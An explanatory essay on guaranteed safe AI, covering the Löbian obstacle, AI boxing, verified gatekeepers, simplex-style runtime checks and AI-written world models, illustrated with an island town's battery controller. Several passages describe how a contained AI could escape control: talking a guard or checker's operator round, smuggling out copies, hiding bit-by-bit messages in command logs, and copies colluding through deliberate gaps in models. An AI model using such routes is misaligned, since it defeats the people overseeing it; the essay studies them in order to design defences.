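Suppose the island town installs an AI controller that may replace itself with a better program. The controller reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action keeps the load on the cable within 10 MW. The proposed successor follows the same rule in the same theory but searches for proofs much faster, so it will find safe actions that the present controller would miss.

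Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents of this sort in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The present controller would try to justify the replacement as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The controller can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. The controller doesn't know which actions those will be, so it needs an argument that covers all of them.
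3. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. So everything the successor does will be safe.

Step 3 looks harmless, but the controller has to prove it in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ.

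This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the denial of φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that T doesn't prove φ, and therefore that adding the denial of φ to T causes no contradiction. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. The denial of φ therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

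Charging the batteries in a peak hour would put 13 MW on the cable, and the controller can easily prove in T that this is unsafe. To approve a successor, the controller must prove that the successor will never do this. The successor would do it only if it found a proof in T that charging then is safe. If T is inconsistent, such a proof exists, because anything follows from a contradiction. To rule this out, the controller would have to prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, it can't. So the controller can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though hardly anyone expects to find a contradiction in arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

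### Three successors, three weaker theories

The controller can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. An agent that reasons in T₃ can then carry out step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₂.

| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
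|---|---|---|
| Original controller | T₃ | One that reasons in T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that reasons in T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that reasons in T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None that reasons in T₀ or anything stronger |

If the first successor kept T₃, the original controller would have to prove in T₃ that whatever T₃ proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. So each successor has to reason with one fewer assumption than the controller that approved it. The third successor can run the batteries but can't approve a fourth that reasons as well as it does.

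A stronger starting theory only postpones this. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million changes to its own code. It would need a million of these assumptions, each stacked on the last. Every change meant to improve the AI would also make it slightly worse at mathematics, so it could prove fewer safe actions safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical workarounds for the obstacle, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. One difficulty is that an agent can also trust its successors too readily. Suppose the cable needs inspecting at some point, and each controller can prove that if it skips the job, its successor will do it. Every controller then skips the job, and the cable is never inspected. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

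### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The controller wouldn't need step 3 if it could predict everything its successor would do. This is easy in the town, where the model has six working states and three possible actions. A successor whose action depends only on the current state must follow one of 3⁶ = 729 tables, and the controller could check the successor's table line by line.

But an AI that could predict its successor's every action would already be as capable as the successor. Yudkowsky (2016) concludes that an agent has to approve another agent's design without knowing its exact future actions, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they let it play Kasparov. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this problem in MIRI's report *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The term, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning reliably about a successor too intelligent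 to predict. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it as one of four topics under "highly reliable agent designs".

Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that some agents that act on proofs can approve successors like themselves, if they can prove some basic "nice" properties of their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives an example of such an environment, a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) with a particular structure. This is real progress, but it depends on the agent being able to prove that its environment is well behaved.

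Others replaced proofs with probabilities, since Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove. The 2013 result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász lets a system hold beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. If P is the probability that the system gives to a statement, its rule is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is certain that its probability for φ lies between a and b, however narrow the range, but it can't be certain of the exact value. This small imprecision is enough to avoid the paradox, but no real computer could run the system.

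Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. It treats beliefs about mathematics like market prices and corrects them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor gradually learns to trust its later beliefs, since they come from more computation, but its early beliefs can be almost anything.

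*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some results about trust for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance. The agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. For every policy that includes self-modification, they construct a fixed policy with the same outward behaviour. If the first policy rewrites its response to a peak hour, the fixed one gives the new response when a peak hour comes. If the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, both policies score the same, so the agent never has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying,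 because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

They then consider an agent that chooses one action at a time. It knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be. This is much closer to Vingean reflection, and the agent still never strictly prefers to modify itself, given several strong assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
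- The agent's separate choices don't work against each other. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and might prefer to be a different kind of agent.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it had already worked out the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

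They describe their results as mathematical sketches and hope that a version of logical induction will lead to theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic". So the research has shown that Löb's theorem doesn't make self-trust impossible, but it hasn't produced a method for certifying a real AI's successor.

### The case for escape

Now suppose the town replaces its controller three times under the newer programme. Call the new controllers π₁, π₂ and π₃. Each time, a prover finds a certificate that the new controller meets the specification ψ in the world model m, and a small checker accepts it. The town relies on three theorems:

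- π₁ meets ψ in m.
- π₂ meets ψ in m.
- π₃ meets ψ in m.

All three can be theorems of the same theory T because none of them refers to what T proves, so no chain of weaker and weaker theories arises.

Step 3 still happens, but people carry it out. The town's engineers believe that whatever T proves is true, so they believe the cable is safe in the model. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it doesn't stop people from reasonably trusting T.

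It also doesn't matter who designed the new controller. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic" about how the core AI system came about. If π₁ designed π₂, the town can ignore π₁'s judgment of π₂ and check the certificate. People then have to trust each new AI, instead of each AI having to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues consider a person's decision whether to trust an AI another case of their problem, and perhaps the more important one.

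Dalrymple argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* that verifying the checker doesn't require an infinite regress of further verifiers, because people can verify it by hand in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean. This is right about the program, since Lean can establish that the checker follows the rules of T correctly. But Lean can't prove that its own rules are sound, so people have to accept those, along with the usual axioms of mathematics. The risk that these are wrong seems very small compared with the chance that the town has misjudged its demand for electricity.

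A gatekeeper needs more care because its rule is about proofs. Suppose it lets through any action that comes with a proof in T that the action is safe. Verifying this gatekeeper in T would require proving in T that whatever T proves safe is safe, which is the forbidden step. The engineers can simply trust T, as before, or they can restrict the gatekeeper to a narrow kind of certificate, such as the table of twelve numbers for the cautious controller. "If a table passes the check, the risk of an overload is within the bound" is an ordinary theorem that T can prove, because checking such a table takes far less than the full power of T. This is like going down one step in the chain of theories, and a gatekeeper that never builds another gatekeeper doesn't need a second step.

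Guaranteed safe AI escapes the Löbian obstacle when it verifies a fixed policy from outside, because its goal is weaker than Yudkowsky's. He wanted an AI that could keep improving itself after people could no longer check its work.

### Where the problem comes back

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system treats the policy and the world model as separate functions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this the traditional picture, in which an agent acts on its environment from outside. A real agent is part of its environment. If the town's controller runs on a computer in the substation, its actions might affect that computer. A world model that leaves out the computer can't represent the controller overwriting its own code, so a proof about that model doesn't rule out such overwriting.

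The engineers could add the computer to the model and then treat a self-modifying controller as one large fixed policy, as in the construction by Demski and colleagues. But the verifier would have to cover everything the controller might turn into.

Suppose the controller can hand over to a successor of its own design at the start of the evening, when the batteries are full. Nobody can predict the design, so the verifier has to assume the worst one that the rules permit. With a 20% chance of a peak in each hour, the risk of an overload within four hours is as follows:

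| What the successor is allowed to do | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Anything | 59.04% |
| Anything, as long as it discharges the batteries in peak hours when it can | 36% |
| The same, but it may not discharge them in ordinary hours | 2.72% |
| The same, but it must also recharge them in ordinary hours | 1.44% |

Only the last rule meets the town's 2% limit, and it leaves the successor nothing to decide. With bigger batteries that stored three units, only four peak hours in a row could cause an overload under the third rule. The risk would be 0.16%, and the successor could choose when to recharge.

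People can therefore bound a successor's behaviour without predicting it, if the system has enough spare capacity to absorb the successor's worst choices. A gatekeeper with a trusted backup controller relies on the same principle. This approach is promising for electricity grids, but it is much less clear what would count as spare capacity if the system's actions include training a powerful language model.

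The town could avoid the difficulty by letting the controller submit a design but not install it. Submitting a design would be harmless in itself, and the engineers would verify it from scratch. But this works only if the controller has no other way to run a program, such as renting a computer elsewhere.

The Löbian obstacle can return when somebody wants to upgrade the checker. Upgrades are likely, since Dalrymple expects the programme to need a new language for certificates. If an AI proposes a faster checker for the same theory, T, then T may well prove that the old checker would accept a translation of any proof the new one accepts. That is a statement about two programs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving it.

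If a new checker has stronger axioms, however, T can't prove them consistent, because it would then be proving its own consistency too. No proof in T can justify the upgrade, so people would have to decide whether to believe the new axioms. This should rarely matter, because engineers hardly ever need new axioms of mathematics. They often need new assumptions about the world, such as a wider range for peak demand, but these were never provable.

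### Bans, size limits and deadlines

The simplest remedy is a specification that forbids the system to design or train other AI systems. The town would lose almost nothing under such a ban. The engineers would have to define what it forbids, because a controller that adjusts its demand forecast every night is, in a sense, training a model. The ban would also have to cover indirect routes. Demski and colleagues warn that an AI could remove its safeguards through "manipulative influence over humans" as well as by changing its own code. For instance, it might write misleading advice for the engineers who train the next version.

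Dalrymple suggests keeping the powerful AI inside a secured computer system and letting out only its plan, in the form of a much smaller neural network. He would also penalise complexity in the plan, so that it has no room for a hidden message as large as a superintelligence. This is a good defence against the AI smuggling out a copy of itself. But a program that trains a large network can be only a few hundred lines long, so a small network with access to enough computers and data could train a successor after it is deployed. Limits on the plan's size therefore have to be combined with strict limits on the computing power that the deployed system can reach.

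Dalrymple's shutdown timer, which he prefers to a shutdown button, would let people change course periodically. Its deadline would also keep the Löbian chain short enough to manage. An agent that will have at most three successors before the deadline can start with T₃ and let each one use a weaker theory. When the time is up, people approve a new agent, which can start with T₃ again.

But the timer stops only the agent and any successors it covers, and the guarantee ends at the deadline. The cautious controller's certificate treats the risk after the four hours as zero, even if the batteries are empty by then. If the next four hours start with empty batteries, the risk of an overload is 23.2%, compared with 1.44% for full ones. The town could deal with this by adding the final battery level to the specification. For a more capable AI, the specification might have to require that nothing the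 AI built is still running at the deadline, which is hard to define for much the same reasons as the ban.

### When AI already designs AI

A ban would forbid some of the work AI companies most want AI to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, says that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

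A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude investigated and rated how far AI had automated them, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Human supervision is also limited in places. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week and passes about 50 of them to people.

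In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes METR's conclusions hard for others to check.

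Claude doesn't approve its successors by proving theorems about them, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for Anthropic. The company's models also change too often to be verified once and for all. In principle, guaranteed safe AI's rule of verifying each version afresh would suit this situation well, since people still decide which models to release. But they would need a world model and a safety specification for a general-purpose language model, and nobody has yet written down the theorem that would have to be proved about Claude's next version. Ammann doesn't recommend guaranteed safe AI even for chatbots.

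## Is a verified gatekeeper a new kind of AI box?

Long before anyone proposed a gatekeeper, people who worried about superintelligence suggested AI boxing, which means cutting off most of an AI's channels to the world while people decide whether to trust it. The AI might run on a computer with no network connection and type its answers on one screen, and a human guard would decide what goes any further. Dalrymple's gatekeeper also stands between a powerful AI and the world, so the old objections to boxes might apply to it too.

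### A guard who can be talked round

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford, examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They considered an "oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found problems with each control method they reviewed. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers can do great harm if people act on them.

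The human guard is an obvious weak point. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran a series of "AI-box experiments", in which he played the AI in typed conversations with people who were sure they would never let it out. Some of them let him out. He kept the conversations secret, and the players were only risking a game, so this is thin evidence about how a trained guard would behave. But Yudkowsky was only a human being, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. (By coincidence, the person playing the guard was called the Gatekeeper.)

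Advocates of Friendly AI had other reasons to think that a box was no substitute for good goals. A box works only while the AI fails to find a way out, and Yudkowsky had ruled out safeguards that depend on an AI staying stupid. A box also becomes less useful as it becomes safer. If people ask a boxed AI how to build a powerful machine and then build it, the AI has affected the world about as much as if it had built the machine itself. If they accept only a few harmless bits of information, they are much safer, but it's hard to think of a question whose answer would be worth the trouble.

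*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a very strict design in which people state a theorem formally and ask a boxed AI to prove it. A proof checker reads the proof, outputs a single bit to report whether it's valid, and throws the proof away, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't choose the answer, since the theorem is either provable or not.

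The same trick works for any question whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The island town could ask whether some controller keeps the risk of an overload at or below 2%. It would learn that one exists, but not which one.

### The channel and its contents

The newer programme needs the controller itself to leave the box. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles boxing, since no output of the AI reaches the world until the verifier has approved it. But they argue that earlier proposals mostly limited the type of channel an AI could use, whereas theirs formally verifies what the AI sends through it.

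The town's controller can send only one of three commands each hour, which is a very narrow channel. A hostile controller could still do damage in the first peak hour by charging the batteries, which would put 13 MW on a cable built for 10. So a narrow channel doesn't protect the town if one of the allowed commands is harmful. A gatekeeper would reject that controller, and in principle it could accept a neural network of any size that came with a valid certificate.

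Verification can also limit how much information a boxed AI can send out. Suppose a boxed superintelligence designs the controller by choosing one of the 729 possible tables of actions. If the evening starts with full batteries, only six of the tables keep the risk of an overload during the next four hours to 2% or less. Those six differ only in what they do when the batteries are already full or when it's too late to save the cable. By choosing among them, the AI could send less than three bits of information to anyone who read the table, and its choice would make no difference to the electricity supply.

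This is a good answer to the complaint that safe boxes are useless, because the town gets a working controller while the AI has almost no freedom in choosing it. But the example works largely because the specification is so tight and the table so small. A looser limit would allow many more tables, and a large neural network could behave exactly like one of the six while its millions of numbers carried other information. Dalrymple's penalty on complicated plans is meant to deal with that.

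### What a proof checker can't be talked into

A checker for the town's certificates compares numbers, so an eloquent argument, threat, bribe or moral appeal attached to a false certificate would have no effect on it. This removes the weakness that the AI-box experiments were meant to expose, at least at this step.

A checker is still a program, though, and programs have bugs. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple wants engineers to verify the whole computing environment before anyone trains a model large enough to cause a serious accident. He would make every computation deterministic, so that no outside information, such as the timing of a signal, could reach the AI. He would also strictly control physical access and have the hardware erase its secrets if anyone broke into the data centre. He admits this would take a lot of engineering. The system would also have to cope with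 physical flaws in hardware like the one behind rowhammer.

These measures would make a very good box, and Dalrymple calls it a box. One is necessary because a proof about a plan does not cover what the AI does while it is still working on the plan. If no plan passes, the policy stays inside, and Dalrymple calls the result "a flop rather than a foom" (a foom is a sudden explosion of AI capability). That is true only if the box holds in the meantime. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes no position on which containment methods to use, which is reasonable for a definition but leaves out a large part of the job.

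Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making containment easier by training a proof-searching AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would never learn to talk to people about anything else and would know little about the outside world, so it would have less opportunity to seek power. But Yudkowsky would not have accepted a safeguard that depends on the AI's ignorance, since a clever enough AI might infer a good deal about people from the mathematics they write. The proposal also fits badly with the plan Dalrymple wrote for ARIA, where the proof-searching systems start as frontier models, which have already been trained on much of the internet.

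People can also still be persuaded, because they read the world models and specifications that AI systems propose. Dalrymple limits those systems to roughly human ability, but Yudkowsky had only human ability when he talked his way out of the box. The auditors would be in a stronger position than his guards were, because they would be reading formal models that other people could check. Dalrymple's plan also avoids training the AI to win people's approval, since people would look at simulated results only to spot safety requirements they had forgotten. But somebody will always have the authority to switch the checker off, and an AI that can't get past the checker might be able to persuade that person.

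Even a perfect checker judges an action only by its effects in the world model. When the town's batteries are full, the commands "charge" and "do nothing" have the same effect on the cable, so a verified controller could choose either one. If a log records the commands, the controller can use these choices to write a message there, one bit at a time, without breaking the specification. Such a message would be harmless from a battery controller but might not be from a superintelligence, and the verifier would have no basis for rejecting it unless the world model included the log and the people who read it.

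### Checking each action as it comes

The gatekeeper described so far verifies a whole controller before letting it out. That may be impossible if the controller is a large neural network. The alternative is to leave the network unverified and check each action it proposes.

Engineers have used a version of this for years under the name "simplex architecture". An advanced controller, which nobody has verified, normally runs the machine. A simpler backup controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it when danger is near. In the original design, engineers had to prove in advance that the backup was safe, which is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Neither controller needs a proof, because the decision module checks a complete escape plan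 before every action. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan, which starts with that command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe, meaning that the machine stays within its limits for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the rest of the old plan.
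5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored plan.

Because of the time limit in the fourth step, the advanced controller just loses its turn if its proposal is too complicated to check, whereas a human guard might give in to an argument too complicated to follow.

The proof that this is safe is a short induction. If the module holds a permanently safe plan at the start of a step, it either keeps that plan or replaces it with another permanently safe one, then carries out the first command. The rest of the plan is still permanently safe, because the plan allowed for every disturbance that could have occurred. So the module also holds a permanently safe plan at the start of the next step. If it starts with one, it therefore always has one, and the machine never leaves its limits. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, so both can be faulty or even malicious.

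The method does assume that the module's check is correct and that the model of the machine is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the second assumption too demanding, since ordinary control theory needs it too. That seems fair for aircraft. They tested the method on a simulated group of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, flown by imperfect neural networks. Two of the aircraft collided without the decision module, but with it the group stayed 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like traffic on a roundabout.

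### The town buys a generator

The island town can't use this method with batteries alone, because a long enough run of peak hours would overload the cable under any plan. Suppose it buys a diesel generator that supplies 2 MW, takes an hour to start and can then run for as long as necessary. The backup plan is to start the generator and, if the startup hour is a peak hour, discharge the batteries during it.

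The gatekeeper's rule is that at the start of every hour, either the batteries must hold at least one unit or the generator must be running. The gatekeeper accepts any action that keeps the load within 10 MW now and ensures the rule will be met at the start of the next hour. Otherwise it uses the backup plan.

On the evening when the thrifty controller blacked out the town in the fourth hour, the gatekeeper would have stepped in an hour earlier.

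| Hour | Demand | Units at the start | Thrifty controller's proposal | Gatekeeper's response | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peak | 2 | Discharge | Accepts, since one unit will be left | 9 MW |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1 | Do nothing | Accepts, since one unit will be left | 7 MW |
| 3 | Peak | 1 | Discharge | Discharges, but also starts the generator | 9 MW |
| 4 | Peak | 0 | Do nothing | Accepts, since the generator is running | 9 MW |

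The proof is by induction. The evening starts with two units, so the rule holds. If it holds at the start of an hour, the town can get through that hour even at peak demand, using either a unit from the batteries or the generator. The gatekeeper then ensures that the rule holds at the start of the next hour, starting the generator if necessary. So the cable never overloads, even if every hour is a peak hour.

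This guarantee depends on demand never exceeding 11 MW and on the generator starting on time, not on the chance of a peak hour. A cold snap that raised that chance from 20% to 50% would invalidate the cautious controller's certificate but not this proof. If the generator failed to start once in a hundred attempts, and the chance of a peak were 20%, the thrifty controller would overload the cable on about one evening in 3,700. Dalrymple allows for such failures. In his version of the black-box design, the verifier certifies only that the backup is "very likely" to succeed, so the induction has to keep a running total of small risks.

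This safety means burning a lot of diesel unnecessarily. With a 20% chance of a peak in each hour, the thrifty controller would make the gatekeeper start the generator on 18% of evenings, but the generator would prevent an overload within the four hours on only 2.7% of evenings. The cautious controller would make the gatekeeper start it on about 10%. Both controllers are equally safe behind the gatekeeper, but the better one keeps control for longer.

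Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, say such filters are too cautious because they check whether the backup could still rescue the machine, when the main controller might have been safe if left alone. They compare three methods, one of which is also called "gatekeeper" but is a specific algorithm for robots and vehicles. It looks for the latest moment at which the backup could take over, while a simpler method checks whether the backup could take over after the next step.

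A drone whose backup manoeuvre is to fly in circles can't circle inside a narrow valley, so the simpler method would keep it out. The gatekeeper algorithm would let the drone enter if it could prove that the drone would come out at the far end with room to circle. Kim and colleagues prove that this algorithm never overrides the main controller where the simpler method would not.

### A shield on a simulated power grid

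A recent experiment shows why the backup matters. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers on a small simulated grid and put a "shield" in front of some of them. Before each action, the shield simulated one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing.

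In a stress test, Malik knocked out a transmission line and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load, as a share of the limit | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned controller | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| The same kind, with the shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller, with the shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

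The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary controller, a large benefit for such a simple device. But the middle row contradicts Malik's description of safety here as "independent of policy quality", because lines still went well over their limits with the shield in place. One likely reason is that nobody had certified doing nothing as a safe fallback. After one line fails, the others may overload unless somebody acts. Looking one step ahead also can't reveal that the grid has entered a state from which it can't recover. The black-box design guards against both problems by allowing an action only when it has a complete plan for reaching safety afterwards.

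The two-level controller did best, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four runs, so the controller itself probably explains most of that result. The stress test didn't include that controller without its shield, which would have shown whether this is right. On a much larger grid that none of the controllers had trained on, all of them survived to the end, including the unshielded ones.

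A backup controller that has been proved safe can do better. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, put a neural network in charge of a small local grid and gave it such a backup. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. This is close to what a gatekeeper has to do with an untrusted AI, though the grid is a system that engineers understand very well.

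### Does every system have a safe state?

All these designs need a safe state to fall back on. A car can pull over, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of aircraft could circle until people intervene. Electricity grids are promising for the same reason. PSAL Oxford's research project *ARIA SAGEflex* is preparing ARIA's gatekeeper workflow for electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, because the learning methods that could coordinate millions of them offer no safety guarantees.

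Pulling over is much harder to define for an AI that writes software, gives advice or designs molecules. Switching it off stops the next action but doesn't take back a message somebody has read or a design somebody has copied. The gatekeeper would have to predict the consequences of a message before letting it out, which would require a model of the reader. For an AI whose main product is words, the gatekeeper's task is close to that of the guard in Yudkowsky's experiments, who also had to judge what would happen if a message got through.

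## Can AI systems be trusted to write the models and the proofs?

Most of the world models that guaranteed safe AI needs, such as a model of how people respond to messages, would take an enormous amount of work, and people probably can't write them all by hand in time. In the older programme, MIRI's researchers tried to work out the hard mathematics themselves before anyone had built a powerful AI, and the AI would take over the proving only once it began to rewrite itself. Under the newer programme, AI would do most of the work from the start, including much of the work on its own safeguards.

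Having AI write the models and proofs could be circular, because an untrusted AI would be supplying the grounds for trusting AI. Whether it is circular depends on which AI does which job and how well people can check the results.

### Which jobs go to which AI

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA assigns the work to copies of one frontier model. It limits the copies that write world models and specifications to "roughly human-level" ability, but allows the proof search and the system that performs the task to be "strongly superhuman".

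Much of the modelling is scientific clerical work. The copies would extract measurements from spreadsheets, charts and engineering drawings, repair inconsistent data, and turn published papers into formal models. They would also propose models and discuss them with scientists. In the island town, one copy might read five years of meter records and suggest that the chance of a peak hour is between 10% and 20%. Another might get the batteries' capacity from the manufacturer's drawings.

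Once people have approved a suggestion, the proof search treats it as true. If the search finds a case where a controller breaks the specification, it can return that case for the controller to train on.

The limit on the modelling copies presumably exists because no proof can show that a world model is right. People have to judge that, so they need to be able to keep up with the copies that write the model. In his 2022 post, Dalrymple hoped that AI help would reduce the human share of the modelling to "something more like code review".

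The limit may be hard to keep. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes AI systems as already superhuman at coding "in narrow settings". If the newest models also exceed human ability at modelling, the programme will have to deliberately use older or weaker ones for that job and accept slower progress.

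### The dangerous part has to be somewhere

Soares raised the circularity objection in 2022, in an essay on why he thought most safety plans avoided the hard part of the problem. He aimed it at Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate services, none of them pursuing long-term goals of its own. Soares expected one of two results. Either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to have "a whole alignment problem" inside it. (He put Drexler's side in the mouth of an "Imaginary Eric", and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.)

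He worried most about what he calls the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Dividing the work among services wouldn't prevent this turn from happening inside one of them.

Dalrymple answered the objection in the discussion below his post later that year. He accepted that the planner, the component that searches for policies, would have "enough AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to be dangerous, but he expects the formal specification and the check against it to keep the planner aimed at the right objective. He also accepted that his plan avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system that people would happily defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise, forced by short timelines and too little progress on the theory.

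Another participant had in mind the more modest problem of building a system that gains a great deal of understanding people lack, enough for some impressive real-world task, without killing anybody. On this view, the danger might arise before the planner is involved, in the AI that builds the world model. The reply was that the world model would mostly consolidate science people already understand. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which is the planner's job, and the formal check covers the planner.

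If that is right, Soares's dilemma is much weaker, since the work that nobody can check by proof doesn't need superhuman intelligence. But the planner also places heavy demands on the world model. A comment below the same post illustrates this with a well-known test case in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and have no other large effect on the world. In the comment's version of the plan, people build a layered model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. To allow for their uncertainty, they keep a set of such models and ask for a policy that probably succeeds in every one. They hope that any trick a hostile AI had in mind would show up in at least one model, so that its policy would fail the test.

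The commenter saw two obvious difficulties. Finding such a policy would more or less require building and aligning an AGI first, and any system capable of the search would also put the theorem under hostile pressure. The commenter also thought that if the idea worked, it should be possible to demonstrate it on a much smaller problem, and reported that Dalrymple agreed.

The town's batteries are an example of what such pressure can do. The town's model has 18 entries, one for each combination of six working states and three actions. Suppose a modelling assistant gets one wrong, writing that discharging the batteries in a peak hour takes 2 MW off the cable even when they are empty. A prover can then correctly show that, in this model, any controller that discharges in every peak hour has no risk of an overload. A planner designed to save money will choose a controller that never recharges,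 because the model makes recharging unnecessary. Once the real batteries are empty, the cable will overload on 59% of evenings if each hour has a 20% chance of a peak.

The planner in this example has no bad intentions. An ordinary mistake in a model does harm only if the system happens to encounter it, but here the search for an efficient plan leads straight to the mistake.

Dalrymple's 2022 design has two defences against such errors. Some of its AI services would look for courses of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. In the faulty model, one such course of events might have empty batteries powering the town for ten peak hours in a row, and any engineer would see the error. The planner would also get all its information from the world model, so it couldn't deliberately exploit differences between the model and reality. ARIA's version weakens the second defence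 because the system that does the work starts as a frontier model and may have learned a good deal that the written model leaves out.

It also starts as a copy of the same model as the assistants, so it might collude with them. An assistant might leave a gap that another copy would recognise and use. Dalrymple accepts Drexler's arguments that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and many different systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky that when two AIs play an unconstrained game, such as a debate before a human judge, the chance that they collude probably approaches certainty as they become superintelligent.

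### Proofs don't need a trustworthy author

How much any of this matters depends on what the AI is writing.

| What the AI writes | What somebody has to establish | What can establish it | A mistake in the town's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Every step follows from the axioms | A small program | A bound of 1% where the true figure is 1.44%, which the checker rejects |
| A specification | It says what people meant | People's judgement | A "blackout" that means only a meter reading of zero |
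| A world model | It allows for everything relevant that can happen | Measurements and expert audit | Empty batteries that still supply power |

Proofs are by far the safest of the three to delegate. Dalrymple also wants to give untrusted AI similar work in algorithms where its guesses affect speed but not correctness. One example is branch and bound, which searches a large range for the worst case by dividing the range into pieces.

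Suppose the chance of a peak hour, *p*, is the same all evening and lies between 10% and 20%, and the town wants to confirm that the cautious controller's risk never exceeds 1.45%. The risk is p³ + (1 − p)p³. If *p* lies between *a* and *b*, the risk can't exceed b³ + (1 − a)b³, which uses the worst value for each part of the formula. Over the whole range, this upper bound is 1.52%, which is too high to confirm the 1.45% limit, so the algorithm has to divide the range.

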